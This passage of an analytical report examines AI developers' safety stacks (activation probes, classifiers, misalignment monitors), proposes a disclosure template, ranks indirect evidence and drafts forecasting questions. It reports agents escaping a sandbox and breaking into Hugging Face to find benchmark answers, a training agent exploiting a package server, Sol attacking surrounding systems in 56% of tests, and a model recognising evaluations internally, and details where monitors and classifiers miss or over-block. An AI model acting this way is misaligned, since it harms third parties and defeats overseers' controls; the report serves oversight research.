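| 5. Thresholds and exact policy wording | Sidhpurwala and colleagues for thresholds; policy wording added here | Regulator only | When the stack changes |
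| 6. Recall and false positive rate for each configuration | GovAI | Public by domain; regulator only by narrow topic | Every 90 days, and after major changes |
| 7. Test date, size, model version, active safeguards and margin of error | McCaslin and colleagues; date added here | Public | With every new result |
| 8. Detection and uplift for monitors that read reasoning | Davies and Bearman | Public | Every 90 days, and with each model release |
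| 9. Results with each layer switched off | New; adapted from McCaslin and colleagues | Public by domain; regulator only by narrow topic | With each major release |
| 10. Log of changes and fixed weaknesses | Sidhpurwala and colleagues | Public, after the fix | When the stack changes |
| 11. Independent statement about withheld details | McCaslin and colleagues | Public | When the withheld details change |

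Developers have already published parts of such a disclosure. OpenAI's account of its misalignment monitor would fill most of fields 1 to 4 for that safeguard, and Anthropic's changelog entry on Fable 5 is a good model for field 10. Field 9 would require the most new work. For a pair of detectors, a company could report the four overlap counts described earlier.

### Objections to a standard template

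Cost is a reasonable concern, but it varies greatly between fields of the disclosure. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM and found that many criteria need only a few sentences. Charnock and colleagues don't estimate costs, but expect most of the expense to come from setting up the process. Testing every configuration would cost far more. A developer with three models, four products and three access tiers could have 36 configurations. It could reduce the work by testing one standard configuration fully, then testing the others only where their safeguards differ.

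A company could also complete the template without telling readers much. To prevent this in STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues replaced vague questions, such as how developers made a test, with specific ones, such as what experience the question-writers had. They also clarified the wording after five people used a draft to score two model reports. But STREAM scores cover only the reporting, so a clear report of a bad test can earn full marks. Software can check that a company has filled in a field, but someone with access to the live system has to check that the answer is true. Davies and Bearman therefore want embedded evaluators or another independent body to repeat their audit.

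Even accurate disclosure may change little. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman concede that reputational pressure may not be enough. But because OpenAI disclosed the problem, customers and regulators could respond to it.

Tiered disclosure addresses much of the worry about helping attackers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would publish a system's design and general hazards but restrict filter thresholds and methods of bypassing safeguards to trusted channels. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) is a precedent for this approach. However, companies could move everything inconvenient into the restricted tier, as they could under the EU code's loose rule on public summaries. A template should therefore fix the public fields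 in advance and require an independent statement for each omission.

Delaying disclosure makes sense for weaknesses that can be fixed, but not for safeguard coverage, because a business choosing a model needs to know which filters currently protect it.

A periodic report is not enough on its own when safeguards change often. If a company changes its safeguards every week, a report every 90 days covers about one version in 13. Charnock and colleagues propose an update after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, but they acknowledge that frequent updates could lead companies to rush. Software could update the descriptive fields, and staff could repeat the tests only after a change that could affect the results, such as a new model, a replaced detector or a different threshold. The log would include the number of changes the developer had made since it last measured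 recall.

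## How can outsiders infer what a stack contains?

Until developers fill in a template like this one, outsiders have to supplement official descriptions with indirect evidence, meaning facts published for another purpose. For example, a billing page written to explain charges may also show which classifiers can block a request. Indirect evidence is strongest when it concerns the live system, identifies the mechanism, and comes from someone who would suffer for getting it wrong. The table ranks seven kinds by these criteria. The ranking is a judgement, and a good example of a lower-ranked kind can be stronger evidence than a poor example of a higher-ranked one.

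| Rank | Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research papers that claim deployment | Type of detector, sometimes performance | The deployed version may differ from the tested one |
| 2 | Product documentation | Models, products and domains covered; action taken | Rarely identifies the type of detector |
| 3 | Benchmark runs in which safeguards fired | How often the stack blocks one kind of work | Gives only totals |
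| 4 | Incident reports | Which safeguards were on or off at a given date | The company often writes the account itself |
| 5 | Bug bounty terms | Harms the company wants to prevent | The target may be a prototype |
| 6 | Job advertisements | What the company plans to build | Plans change |
| 7 | Compute costs | Which designs would save money | Shows a motive, not a fact |

Research papers come first because the people who built a detector can describe it in detail. The two papers on probes discussed earlier are useful but incomplete. Kramár and colleagues establish that Gemini has probes but do not specify which design. Cunningham and colleagues leave it unclear whether their system was live on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which a launch date and a named product would have settled.

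### What product documentation gives away

Companies that build on Claude need Anthropic's documentation to tell them what their software will receive when a classifier blocks a request. Mistakes in it could break their products, so Anthropic has a strong reason to keep it accurate.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page for these developers, lists six models with safety classifiers that can decline a request: Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5.5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The classifiers cover Anthropic's small Haiku model as well as its most capable ones. Each classifier refusal comes with a category that names the policy area. The model's own refusals have the same general label, but according to Anthropic's guide to fallback billing, the category shows which classifier blocked a request. Customers should therefore be able to tell a classifier's refusals from the model's own, which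 they can't do from a refusal rate in a system card.

The list could mislead a reader who treated it as complete. Opus 4.8 isn't on it, but Anthropic writes in the Opus 5 system card that both models have the same ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, including real-time classifiers. The page probably lists only the models that use this way of reporting a block.

Outsiders can infer from Anthropic's billing rules which of its classifiers probably block harmless requests more often. According to an Anthropic help page, customers pay for a request blocked before Claude responds only if the biology, distillation or frontier AI development classifier blocked it. Anthropic charges in those three categories to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and notes that its false positive rates were lowest there as of September 2026. Cybersecurity isn't one of the three, so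 the cyber classifiers probably block harmless requests more often than the biology classifiers do. The page doesn't give the rates, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Under a separate rule on the same page, customers pay for the text they have already received when Anthropic cuts an answer off partway. Some safeguards therefore act before the answer starts, and others act while the model is writing it. An activation probe or a classifier that reads text could work at either point, so the timing doesn't show which kind of detector acted.

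Documentation from cloud resellers can show where a safeguard applies. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, tells customers how to resend a request to Opus 4.8 after Fable 5 refuses it, and how to have Opus continue from where Fable stopped. Fable's blocks therefore also affect customers who use the model through AWS. The instructions don't establish who runs the classifiers there, or whether their thresholds match those on Anthropic's own platform.

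OpenAI's notices to users can be harder to interpret. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI warns that the system may slow, pause or stop legitimate work that looks like cyber misuse or unauthorised behaviour by the model. This can happen in long-running tasks, or in work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A customer whose task stops may therefore not know whether the misuse monitor or the misalignment monitor stopped it.

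### What a benchmark run reveals

FrontierBench v0.1 has 74 difficult tasks that an AI agent carries out in a command-line environment, many of them in science and engineering. The primary source for how often safeguards interrupted these tasks is Anthropic's Opus 5 system card. Anthropic ran the benchmark itself and reported these results:

| Model | API calls flagged | Trials affected | Average score |
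|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42% | 26% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | 37.5% |

When a classifier blocked Fable, a Claude model, Opus 4.8 took over. Opus 4.8 scored only 18.7% by itself, so the blocks probably lowered Fable's score. A reader who didn't know about the blocks might mistake their effect for a limit on Fable's ability.

The gap between 5% and 42% mostly reflects what Anthropic chose to block. Anthropic lets Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities and blocks it less often on defensive work, such as patching known flaws. Fable 5 also has the broader classifiers for biology and frontier AI development described earlier. FrontierBench includes tasks in computational biology and in making GPUs run faster, so these classifiers may account for much of the gap. Anthropic doesn't break the flags down by category, so outsiders can't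 tell how much each difference contributed.

The percentages of calls flagged also exaggerate how many separate decisions the classifiers made. They flagged 42% of Fable's calls, but those calls came from only 26% of its trials. Even if the classifiers flagged every call in those trials, the trials must have averaged at least twice as many calls as the others. An agent usually sends its earlier work along with each new call, so one suspicious passage could trigger flags repeatedly. The share of trials is a better guide to how many tasks the safeguards disrupted.

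Neither percentage measures how well the safeguards catch attackers. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's cyber classifiers catch nearly as many of the company's harmful test examples as Fable 5's do, but someone who saw only the FrontierBench results might guess that Opus 5 has much weaker protection. The 42% is also a poor estimate of what ordinary customers experience. According to Mowshowitz's commentary, discussed earlier, around 5% of ordinary queries triggered Fable's classifiers.

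Readers can't infer the type of detector from the percentages, because the same type can produce very different rates under different policies. Anthropic writes that Fable's cyber classifier also applies to Opus 5, with the exception for source code. A single text classifier with a suitable threshold could also have flagged 5% of calls. Readers know that Opus 5 has a probe followed by a language-model classifier because Anthropic describes them elsewhere in the card.

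OpenAI runs activation classifiers and a two-tier monitor on Sol, but Anthropic saw no blocks. The absence of visible blocks is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks safeguards. The monitor's first tier may have flagged some of the biology tasks and the second tier cleared them, in which case Anthropic would have seen an ordinary answer. OpenAI's policy may also allow these tasks.

Readers also have to check whether the safeguards were on, since Anthropic turned them off for the cyber capability tests in the same card.

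Outsiders can sometimes learn more from notes on methods than from scores. To test how Opus 5 handles searches for vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled real traffic "from our monitoring linear probes". This phrase shows that Anthropic uses linear probes, the simplest probe design, to find relevant conversations, but these may not be the probes that block requests.

In another chapter, on harms such as extremism and self-harm, Anthropic notes that the results leave out production safeguards "such as real-time probes". Anthropic may therefore use probes against these harms as well as cyberattacks. The evidence for this is weaker, because the phrase could describe Claude's safeguards in general and doesn't link a probe to any particular harm.

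### What the Hugging Face incident reveals

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks agents to turn software flaws into working attacks. The agents ran in a sandbox with no direct internet access. They escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages, then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the benchmark.

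In its first account, published on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models in the test had "reduced cyber refusals" and ran without the production classifiers that block high-risk cyber activity. OpenAI's technical report and an accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both published on August 26, identify further differences between the test setup and the product. The table combines the three accounts.

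| Safeguard | In customers' products in July | During the test | What OpenAI found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Yes | Reduced | No separate result |
| Cyber classifiers | Yes | Off | Would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym answers |
| Codex system prompt and surrounding software | Yes | Simpler, generic prompts | Can cut attempts to compromise out-of-scope systems to under 1% of the earlier rate |
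| Auto-review | Yes, as a mode in Codex | Off | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Not established | Off for these tests | August version would have alerted security over a day before the breach |

Auto-review adds to the OpenAI stack described earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, a second model checks actions that need elevated permissions before the agent carries them out, and can block an action or ask the user to confirm it. OpenAI recommends the mode to customers, so outsiders can't assume every Codex customer had it on.

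It is unclear which setup produced the improvement in the third row, because OpenAI credits the Codex setup in the technical report but the ChatGPT setup in the post. Either way, the result concerns instructions that make a model less likely to attack other systems and provides no evidence about a detector.

A safeguard's absence from the test doesn't prove that customers had it. OpenAI reports that it was already monitoring chains of thought in many frontier training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in the tests that led to the breach. The first misalignment monitor that OpenAI documents for customers came with Astra in September. The phrase "deployment safeguards" can also cover safeguards on use by OpenAI's own staff. In July, OpenAI used it for measures described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which it had published the day before.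 These included monitoring a model's whole sequence of actions, which OpenAI had added before restoring limited internal access to a long-running model.

OpenAI's claims about what its safeguards would have done became stronger. In the August technical report, it wrote that its production safeguards "would have detected" the incident as unsafe. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it wrote that, based on retrospective testing, it believed those safeguards "would have prevented" the incident. Detection prevents harm only if something then stops the agent. OpenAI says its production systems can block dangerous cyber tasks, so the stronger claim is plausible, but it doesn't publish a replay of the whole incident with every production safeguard turned on.

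ExploitGym is also an easy case for a cyber classifier, because its tasks openly ask for attacks. If the classifiers had been on, they might have blocked the tasks before any agent tried to escape. An earlier episode in the technical report would have been a harder test. In May, an agent in a training run was supposed to fill in a spreadsheet but couldn't open the linked files, so it tried to exploit the package server to reach them. A classifier would have had little reason to block the original request and would have had to detect the change in the agent's behaviour partway through. OpenAI doesn't report whether its production safeguards would have stopped that agent.

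The chain-of-thought monitoring result has a different weakness. OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the August version included these improvements, its success on the July records is weaker evidence of how it would handle something new.

A later experiment showed that OpenAI can run safeguards without letting them act. OpenAI says the safeguards were in "observation-only mode", which resembles a shadow deployment. Agents in the experiment received difficult ExploitGym tasks along with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

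Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, provides evidence from outside OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. The company first sent the material to leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

Hugging Face's account is good evidence that several companies' products blocked real attack code in July 2026, even when a defender submitted it. Hugging Face doesn't name the providers, and "guardrails" could mean trained refusals, classifiers or both. The company also has a commercial interest in showing the value of open models, but it was describing a practical problem during an emergency, and the blocks match what OpenAI and Anthropic say about their policies.

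A company's later accounts shouldn't count as separate confirmation of its earlier ones. OpenAI's July post, August post, technical report and September post all rely on one internal investigation. Hugging Face's experience with the blocked requests is independent of that investigation but concerns a narrower question.

### What bug bounties and job advertisements can show

The terms of a bug bounty can show which products a company wants people to attack and which failures it will pay for. If a company pays only for universal jailbreaks in biology, it presumably considers them a serious threat and has a defence it wants to test. The terms usually reveal less about how that defence works, because participants only need to know the goal.

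In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic lists a bug bounty among its protections against chemical and biological weapons, next to real-time classifiers. It describes its cyber safeguards in more detail, and it hired outside firms to test them. An outsider who inferred coverage from the bounty alone might wrongly conclude that cybersecurity had no comparable protection.

Anthropic's own tests cover ransomware, large-scale data theft, attacks on known software flaws and self-copying programs, so it presumably intends the safeguards to stop all four. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours attacking the safeguards and completed one task, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. These results suggest that the safeguards work against short attacks, but they don't show which layer stopped the testers.

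A bounty can also involve a system that customers never use. For the January 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, red-teamers attacked systems that included different designs built for comparison. A participant who learned that one of them used a cascade would not have known whether the version of Claude available to customers used the same one.

Job advertisements are weaker evidence still because they describe work that has yet to be done. Suppose a company advertises for an engineer to train and deploy activation probes for fraud detection. The advertisement would suggest that the company is serious about using probes against fraud, but the company might be replacing an existing probe, building its first one or exploring an idea that it later drops. An advertisement for someone to maintain a named production system would be better evidence because the system would already have to exist.

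Advertisements can also stay online after a company's plans change, and recruiters may list every technique a candidate might find attractive. They are mainly useful to forecasters for deciding where to look next. A later system card that mentions a fraud probe would be much stronger evidence than the advertisement, and would give a date by which the probe existed.

### Why cost points towards probes without proving them

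Published costs give any developer that screens all its traffic a strong reason to put a probe first. In the Anthropic papers discussed earlier, full classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, against an illustrative 0.1% for a probe. If the probe screens everything and passes only some exchanges to the classifiers, the cost formula for a cascade gives:

added compute = 0.1% + 23.7% × share of traffic passed on

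| Share passed on by the probe | Added compute |
|---|---|
| No probe: classifiers read everything | 23.7% |
| 50% | 12.0% |
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 5.5%, as in Anthropic's shadow deployment | 1.4% |

This calculation assumes that checking an exchange takes the same compute however it reached the classifiers. On these figures, the probe saves compute if it keeps even 0.5% of traffic away from the classifiers, so a probe doesn't have to be very selective to be worthwhile.

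A developer can save money by using a probe, but other methods also reduce costs. A small text classifier can screen traffic before a larger one, as in the two-stage cascade in the January 2026 paper, and pattern searches like Google's can find some suspicious text inexpensively. Cost is therefore a stronger reason to predict that a company uses some inexpensive first stage than to predict that it uses a probe.

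A developer might also accept the higher compute use, as Anthropic did when it first deployed full classifiers in 2025, or run its detectors only for certain uses, as OpenAI does with its activation classifiers. The compute figures exclude the work of retraining probes for each new model.

OpenAI gave detectors that read activations to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra but not to Luna, the cheapest model in the family. An outsider reasoning from cost alone might have predicted that Luna would get one first, because a separate classifier of a given size would probably add a larger percentage to Luna's running costs than to Sol's.

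A company's statement about how much compute a safeguard uses is better evidence of what the safeguard contains than the company's motive to save compute. OpenAI says that Astra's misalignment monitor runs "at significant compute cost". A probe that added only 0.1% to compute would hardly fit that description, so the monitor probably includes something that uses more, such as a language model that reads the agent's reasoning and actions. A detector that uses little compute could still select which cases the language model reads.

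## How can a forecast about safety stacks be written so that public evidence can settle it?

Suppose one person bets that AI safety in 2028 will still rest mainly on training models to prefer good answers, and another bets that it will rest on probes and other tools that act on a model's internals. In 2029, both could read every system card and claim to have won, because a stack with several layers doesn't have to rest mainly on any one of them.

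Vague wording led to a dispute over a simpler bet. In 2016, two people bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mostly of cultured animal product for under $100 by the end of 2021. According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the bet didn't make clear what counted as a "restaurant" or as "regularly" selling something, and an arbiter had to settle it.

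### Three measures of "mainly"

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 harmful requests reach a model and its training makes it refuse 900. Suppose also that a probe-based filter has 95% recall and that its mistakes are independent of the model's, so it catches 95% of harmful requests whether or not the model refuses them. The filter then stops 95 of the remaining 100, and five get through.

If we credit each blocked request to the layer that stops it first, training stops 90% of the requests. If we instead judge each layer by the harm that removing it would cause, the filter matters about twice as much as the training. Without the filter, 100 requests get through, which is 95 more than with both layers in place. Without the training, the filter screens all 1,000 requests and misses 50, which is 45 more than with both layers.

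A third measure, the Shapley value from game theory, averages what each layer adds when it comes first and when it comes second. Training adds 900 when it comes first and 45 when it comes second. The filter adds 950 when it comes first and 95 when it comes second.

| Measure | Training | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Requests stopped first | 900 | 95 |
| Extra requests that get through if the layer is removed | 45 | 95 |
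| Average of both orders | 472.5 | 522.5 |

Real layers may fail on the same requests, since a well-disguised request can get past both the filter and the model's training. In the next table, the filter's overall recall stays at 95%, so it alone misses 50 of the 1,000 requests, but the number of those 50 that also get past the model's training varies.

| Requests that get past both layers | Extra without the filter | Extra without the training |
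|---|---|---|
| 5 (independent mistakes) | 95 | 45 |
| 30 (partial overlap) | 70 | 20 |
| 50 (complete overlap) | 50 | 0 |

With complete overlap, the training adds no protection, yet it is the first layer to stop 900 of the 950 blocked requests, or 95%. The difference between the last two columns is always 50, because it equals the difference between what the two layers miss alone (100 and 50). Overlap therefore changes how much each layer adds, but not which one adds more. To rank the layers by how much they add, an outsider needs only the number of requests that get past the training alone and the number that get past the filter alone, both from the same test set.

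Developers have published little about this overlap. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to reduce it. Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with text classifiers, but not with trained refusal. A probe reads the same model that decides whether to refuse, so a disguise that changes how the model represents a request could plausibly get past both the probe and the trained refusal.

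Cascades make the removal test harder to apply. If a probe only determines which exchanges go to a classifier, a developer could remove the probe, send every exchange to the classifier and catch at least as many attacks. Such a probe lowers running costs without adding protection. In the system Cunningham and colleagues built, the probe's score also counts towards the final decision, so removing it could let more attacks through.

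The choice of test can matter more than the choice of measure. GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe prompts in OpenAI's ordinary biology test. But when OpenAI used jailbreak prompts written to defeat earlier GPT models, Sol refused 10.3% of the severe biology prompts, while GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2%. A bettor could use the first test to argue that Sol's safety comes mainly from training, and the second to argue the opposite.

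### Which safeguards belong on each side?

The answer also depends on the model's stage of development or deployment. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) that it relies on "different layers at different stages". During training, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring because it is less certain that the model is aligned. Once more people have access to the model, alignment and system-level controls become more important. A forecast about "AI safety" would have to combine these stages, so a question about safeguards on customers' traffic is easier to settle.

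Some safeguards fit neither side of the bet. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude judges its own conversations. After each response, Anthropic's system adds a short instruction, and Claude reports whether the conversation may involve a harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review it. On Claude Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

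Self-assessment produces a written judgement, so it isn't a probe. It depends on abilities the model gained in training, but it doesn't train the model to prefer good answers. But because it saves compute by reusing internal calculations that Claude stored while answering, someone who had bet on "tools that act on model internals" might still try to count it as a win.

Other tools act on a model's internals but never screen a customer's request. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one that translates a model's activations into ordinary text. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model represented its situation as an evaluation internally but not in its output. Such an audit may make a model safer, but a forecast question about deployed safeguards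 has to exclude it explicitly.

### What should a forecaster conclude from silence?

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain developer runs probes, and the developer's documents don't mention any. How far this silence should lower the estimate depends on how often developers with probes disclose them. If no developer falsely claims to have probes, Bayes' rule gives:

chance of probes after silence = p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)

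Here p is the forecaster's estimate, before reading the documents, of the chance that a developer uses probes, and d is the share of developers using probes that disclose them. The values below are illustrative because nobody knows the real disclosure rate.

If 50 of 100 developers run probes and 60% of those 50 disclose them, 30 developers disclose probes and 70 do not. Of those 70, 20 have probes, or 29%. If only 20% of the developers with probes disclose them, 40 of the 90 silent developers have probes, or 44%, so when few developers disclose their probes, silence is weak evidence that a developer has none.

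A second or third document that doesn't mention a probe usually adds less evidence than the first. If each document had an independent 20% chance of disclosing an existing probe, three omissions would lower the estimated probability that one exists to 34%. But a company that has decided to keep its detectors secret will omit them every time, so the right estimate could stay close to the 44% reached after the first document.

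### The dated record of disclosed probes

No developer appears to have disclosed a live probe in 2025, and the work published on probes that year was research. The public record for 2026 is much fuller.

| Disclosed in 2026 | Developer | Use of probes | On customers' traffic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic | Probe and classifier tested with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | In shadow deployment; live use unclear |
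| January | Google | Probes against cyber misuse of Gemini | Yes, start date not given |
| February | Anthropic | Cyber probes for Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes |
| June | OpenAI | Activation classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | Yes, for selected partners at first |
| July | Anthropic | Cyber probe on Claude Opus 5 | Yes |
| September | Anthropic | Cyber probe on Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes |
| September | OpenAI | Activation classifiers on GPT-6 Astra | Yes |
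| Autumn | Google | "Introspection probes" on Gemini 4 Argon | Yes |
| October | OpenAI | First layer of internal monitoring | No |

The February entry dates Anthropic's live probes earlier than the system cards discussed so far. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was deploying probes with Opus 4.6 to flag potential misuse in real time. Cyber Security News reported six probes, all for cybersecurity.

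OpenAI named the activation classifiers in June, in the preview card that came with the limited release of GPT-5.6. Quartz (2026) reported the launch to government-approved partners on June 26.

Without the last column, the internal monitoring in the October entry could be miscounted as another safeguard for customers. The contents of OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) list activation probes as "Layer 0" of this monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, it covers frontier training runs, evaluations and staff use of Codex.

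Commentators can also describe an experiment as a deployment. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research digest on the forum LessWrong, reviewed the two January papers and concluded that probes were now a "deployed component" of frontier safety infrastructure. That was accurate for Google, but Anthropic's paper clearly established only a shadow deployment.

Two biases make the record a poor measure of how many developers use probes. One is the lag between deployment and disclosure. Anthropic had used self-assessment since June 2026 but did not describe it until October 16, about four months later. Google's lag is unknown because Kramár and colleagues give no start date. If a four-month lag is typical, the most recent months of any record will show fewer deployments than there were, and a forecaster who extends the trend will mistake announcement dates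 for adoption dates.

The other bias is that the record overrepresents open developers. Every entry comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which also publish more technical detail than most of their competitors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three open developers and three secretive ones run probes, and that each open developer has a 90% chance of disclosing them and each secretive one has a 10% chance. On average, the record would include 2.7 open developers and 0.3 secretive ones. A reader might conclude that open developers use probes nine times as often, although the two groups use them equally.

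### What existing forecasting questions can teach

Forecasting platforms don't appear to have a question about probes on customers' traffic. The closest questions on Metaculus are about outside rules and tests. One asks whether the US will mandate safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029, and another asked whether leading labs would have their models evaluated for dangerous behaviour before 2026.

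Two prediction markets copied from Metaculus show different ways to handle a company's statements. *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* resolves as Yes if a company announces such a pause for safety reasons before 2026, and No otherwise. This rule makes sense because the question is about an announcement, and a company that paused in secret would not have made one.

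*When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* depends on what Anthropic reports about a level in its own safety policy. Anthropic has defined the level, which helps, but can change or abandon it. Questions about probes would have a similar problem if they used developers' terms, since OpenAI writes "activation classifiers" and Google writes "introspection probes". A question should therefore describe what the detector does.

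Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* distinguishes between predicting what a source will report and predicting the "true answer", and assumes the true answer unless the question writer specifies otherwise. For a hidden safeguard, the two can differ for years. The checklist also recommends absolute dates, fallback sources where the true answer matters, and a headline that matches the scope of the detailed criteria.

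### Three questions that public evidence could settle

*1. Will at least five of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI disclose by June 30, 2029, that a probe screened their customers' traffic in 2028?*

- Criteria: the detector reads the activations of the model that is answering, and can block, pause or escalate a conversation or alert a reviewer. Its name doesn't matter. Shadow deployments, internal monitoring and audits before release don't count.
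- Sources: the developer's own cards, reports, papers and product documentation, or findings by a regulator or auditor with access to the system. Commentary doesn't count.
- Missing evidence: a developer that discloses nothing counts as a No.

The extra six months allow for the lag. The headline asks about disclosure, so forecasters know that a secret probe won't help them win.

Forecasters also have to estimate how likely developers are to disclose the probes they run. Suppose Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all qualify, so at least two of the other five must also qualify. If each of the five has a 50% chance of running probes, a 60% disclosure rate gives each a 30% chance of qualifying. The chance that at least two do is then 47%, assuming they act independently. With a 20% disclosure rate, it falls to 8%. Two forecasters could therefore agree on how many developers use probes and still give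 very different probabilities.

*2. In the first qualifying test published in 2028, will fewer harmful requests get past a probe-based filter alone than past the model's trained refusal alone?*

- Criteria: both layers face the same 1,000 or more requests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, at the settings used in a product. Nobody may have selected the requests because they had already beaten either layer. The filter includes any classifier to which the probe passes cases.
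- Sources: a report by the developer or an outside evaluator that gives both counts and both false positive rates.
- Missing evidence: if nobody publishes such a test by December 31, 2028, the question is void and nobody's score changes.

This question uses the removal measure, which needs only the two counts. Testers would have to run the filter on a version of the model without trained refusals. SecureBio has tested such a version of Sol, so this is practical, although the developer might have to retrain the probe to fit it. If no test is published, the question is void, because counting a missing test as a No would reward people for predicting secrecy. But no developer has published these results so far, so the question will probably end up void.

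*3. Will OpenAI's system card for its most capable generally available model on December 31, 2028, describe a detector that reads activations and can stop an answer?*

- Criteria: the card describes the detector as part of the product for ordinary customers. Trusted access versions don't count.
- Sources: the card listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page on March 31, 2029, and any earlier card whose safeguards it adopts.
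- Missing evidence: if these documents don't mention such a detector, the answer is No. If OpenAI has published no card for the model by March 31, 2029, the question is void.

The rule about earlier cards matters because developers sometimes describe a model's safeguards by referring to those of an earlier model. In its September appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI writes only that the models have the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. A reader who checked the appendix alone would miss the activation classifiers on GPT-6 Sol.

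The third question is the easiest to settle but the least informative, because it covers only one company. It could also resolve as No because OpenAI shortened its cards. The first question covers the industry better, and only the second measures how much protection the probe-based filter provides.

### A badly written question

*Will interpretability become the main safeguard at leading AI labs by 2028, according to their system cards?*

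This forecast is ambiguous, even though it has a date and a source. "By 2028" could mean before the year starts or before it ends, and forecasters could disagree about which labs are "leading". "Interpretability" could include a probe on live traffic, an audit before release or a research tool. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for technical forecasting questions, lists this kind of ambiguity first among the ways a question can fail.

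System cards don't report how much each safeguard contributes, so they don't show which one is "main". A forecast that interpretability will be a lab's main safeguard could be confirmed only if the lab used those words, and the Metaculus checklist advises against questions that depend on someone using a particular phrase.

The question also has no rule for missing evidence. If missing evidence counts as a No, forecasters can answer close to 0% without knowing anything about the safeguards. If the answer must instead match what is true of the safeguards, whoever resolves the question would need test results that the labs don't publish.
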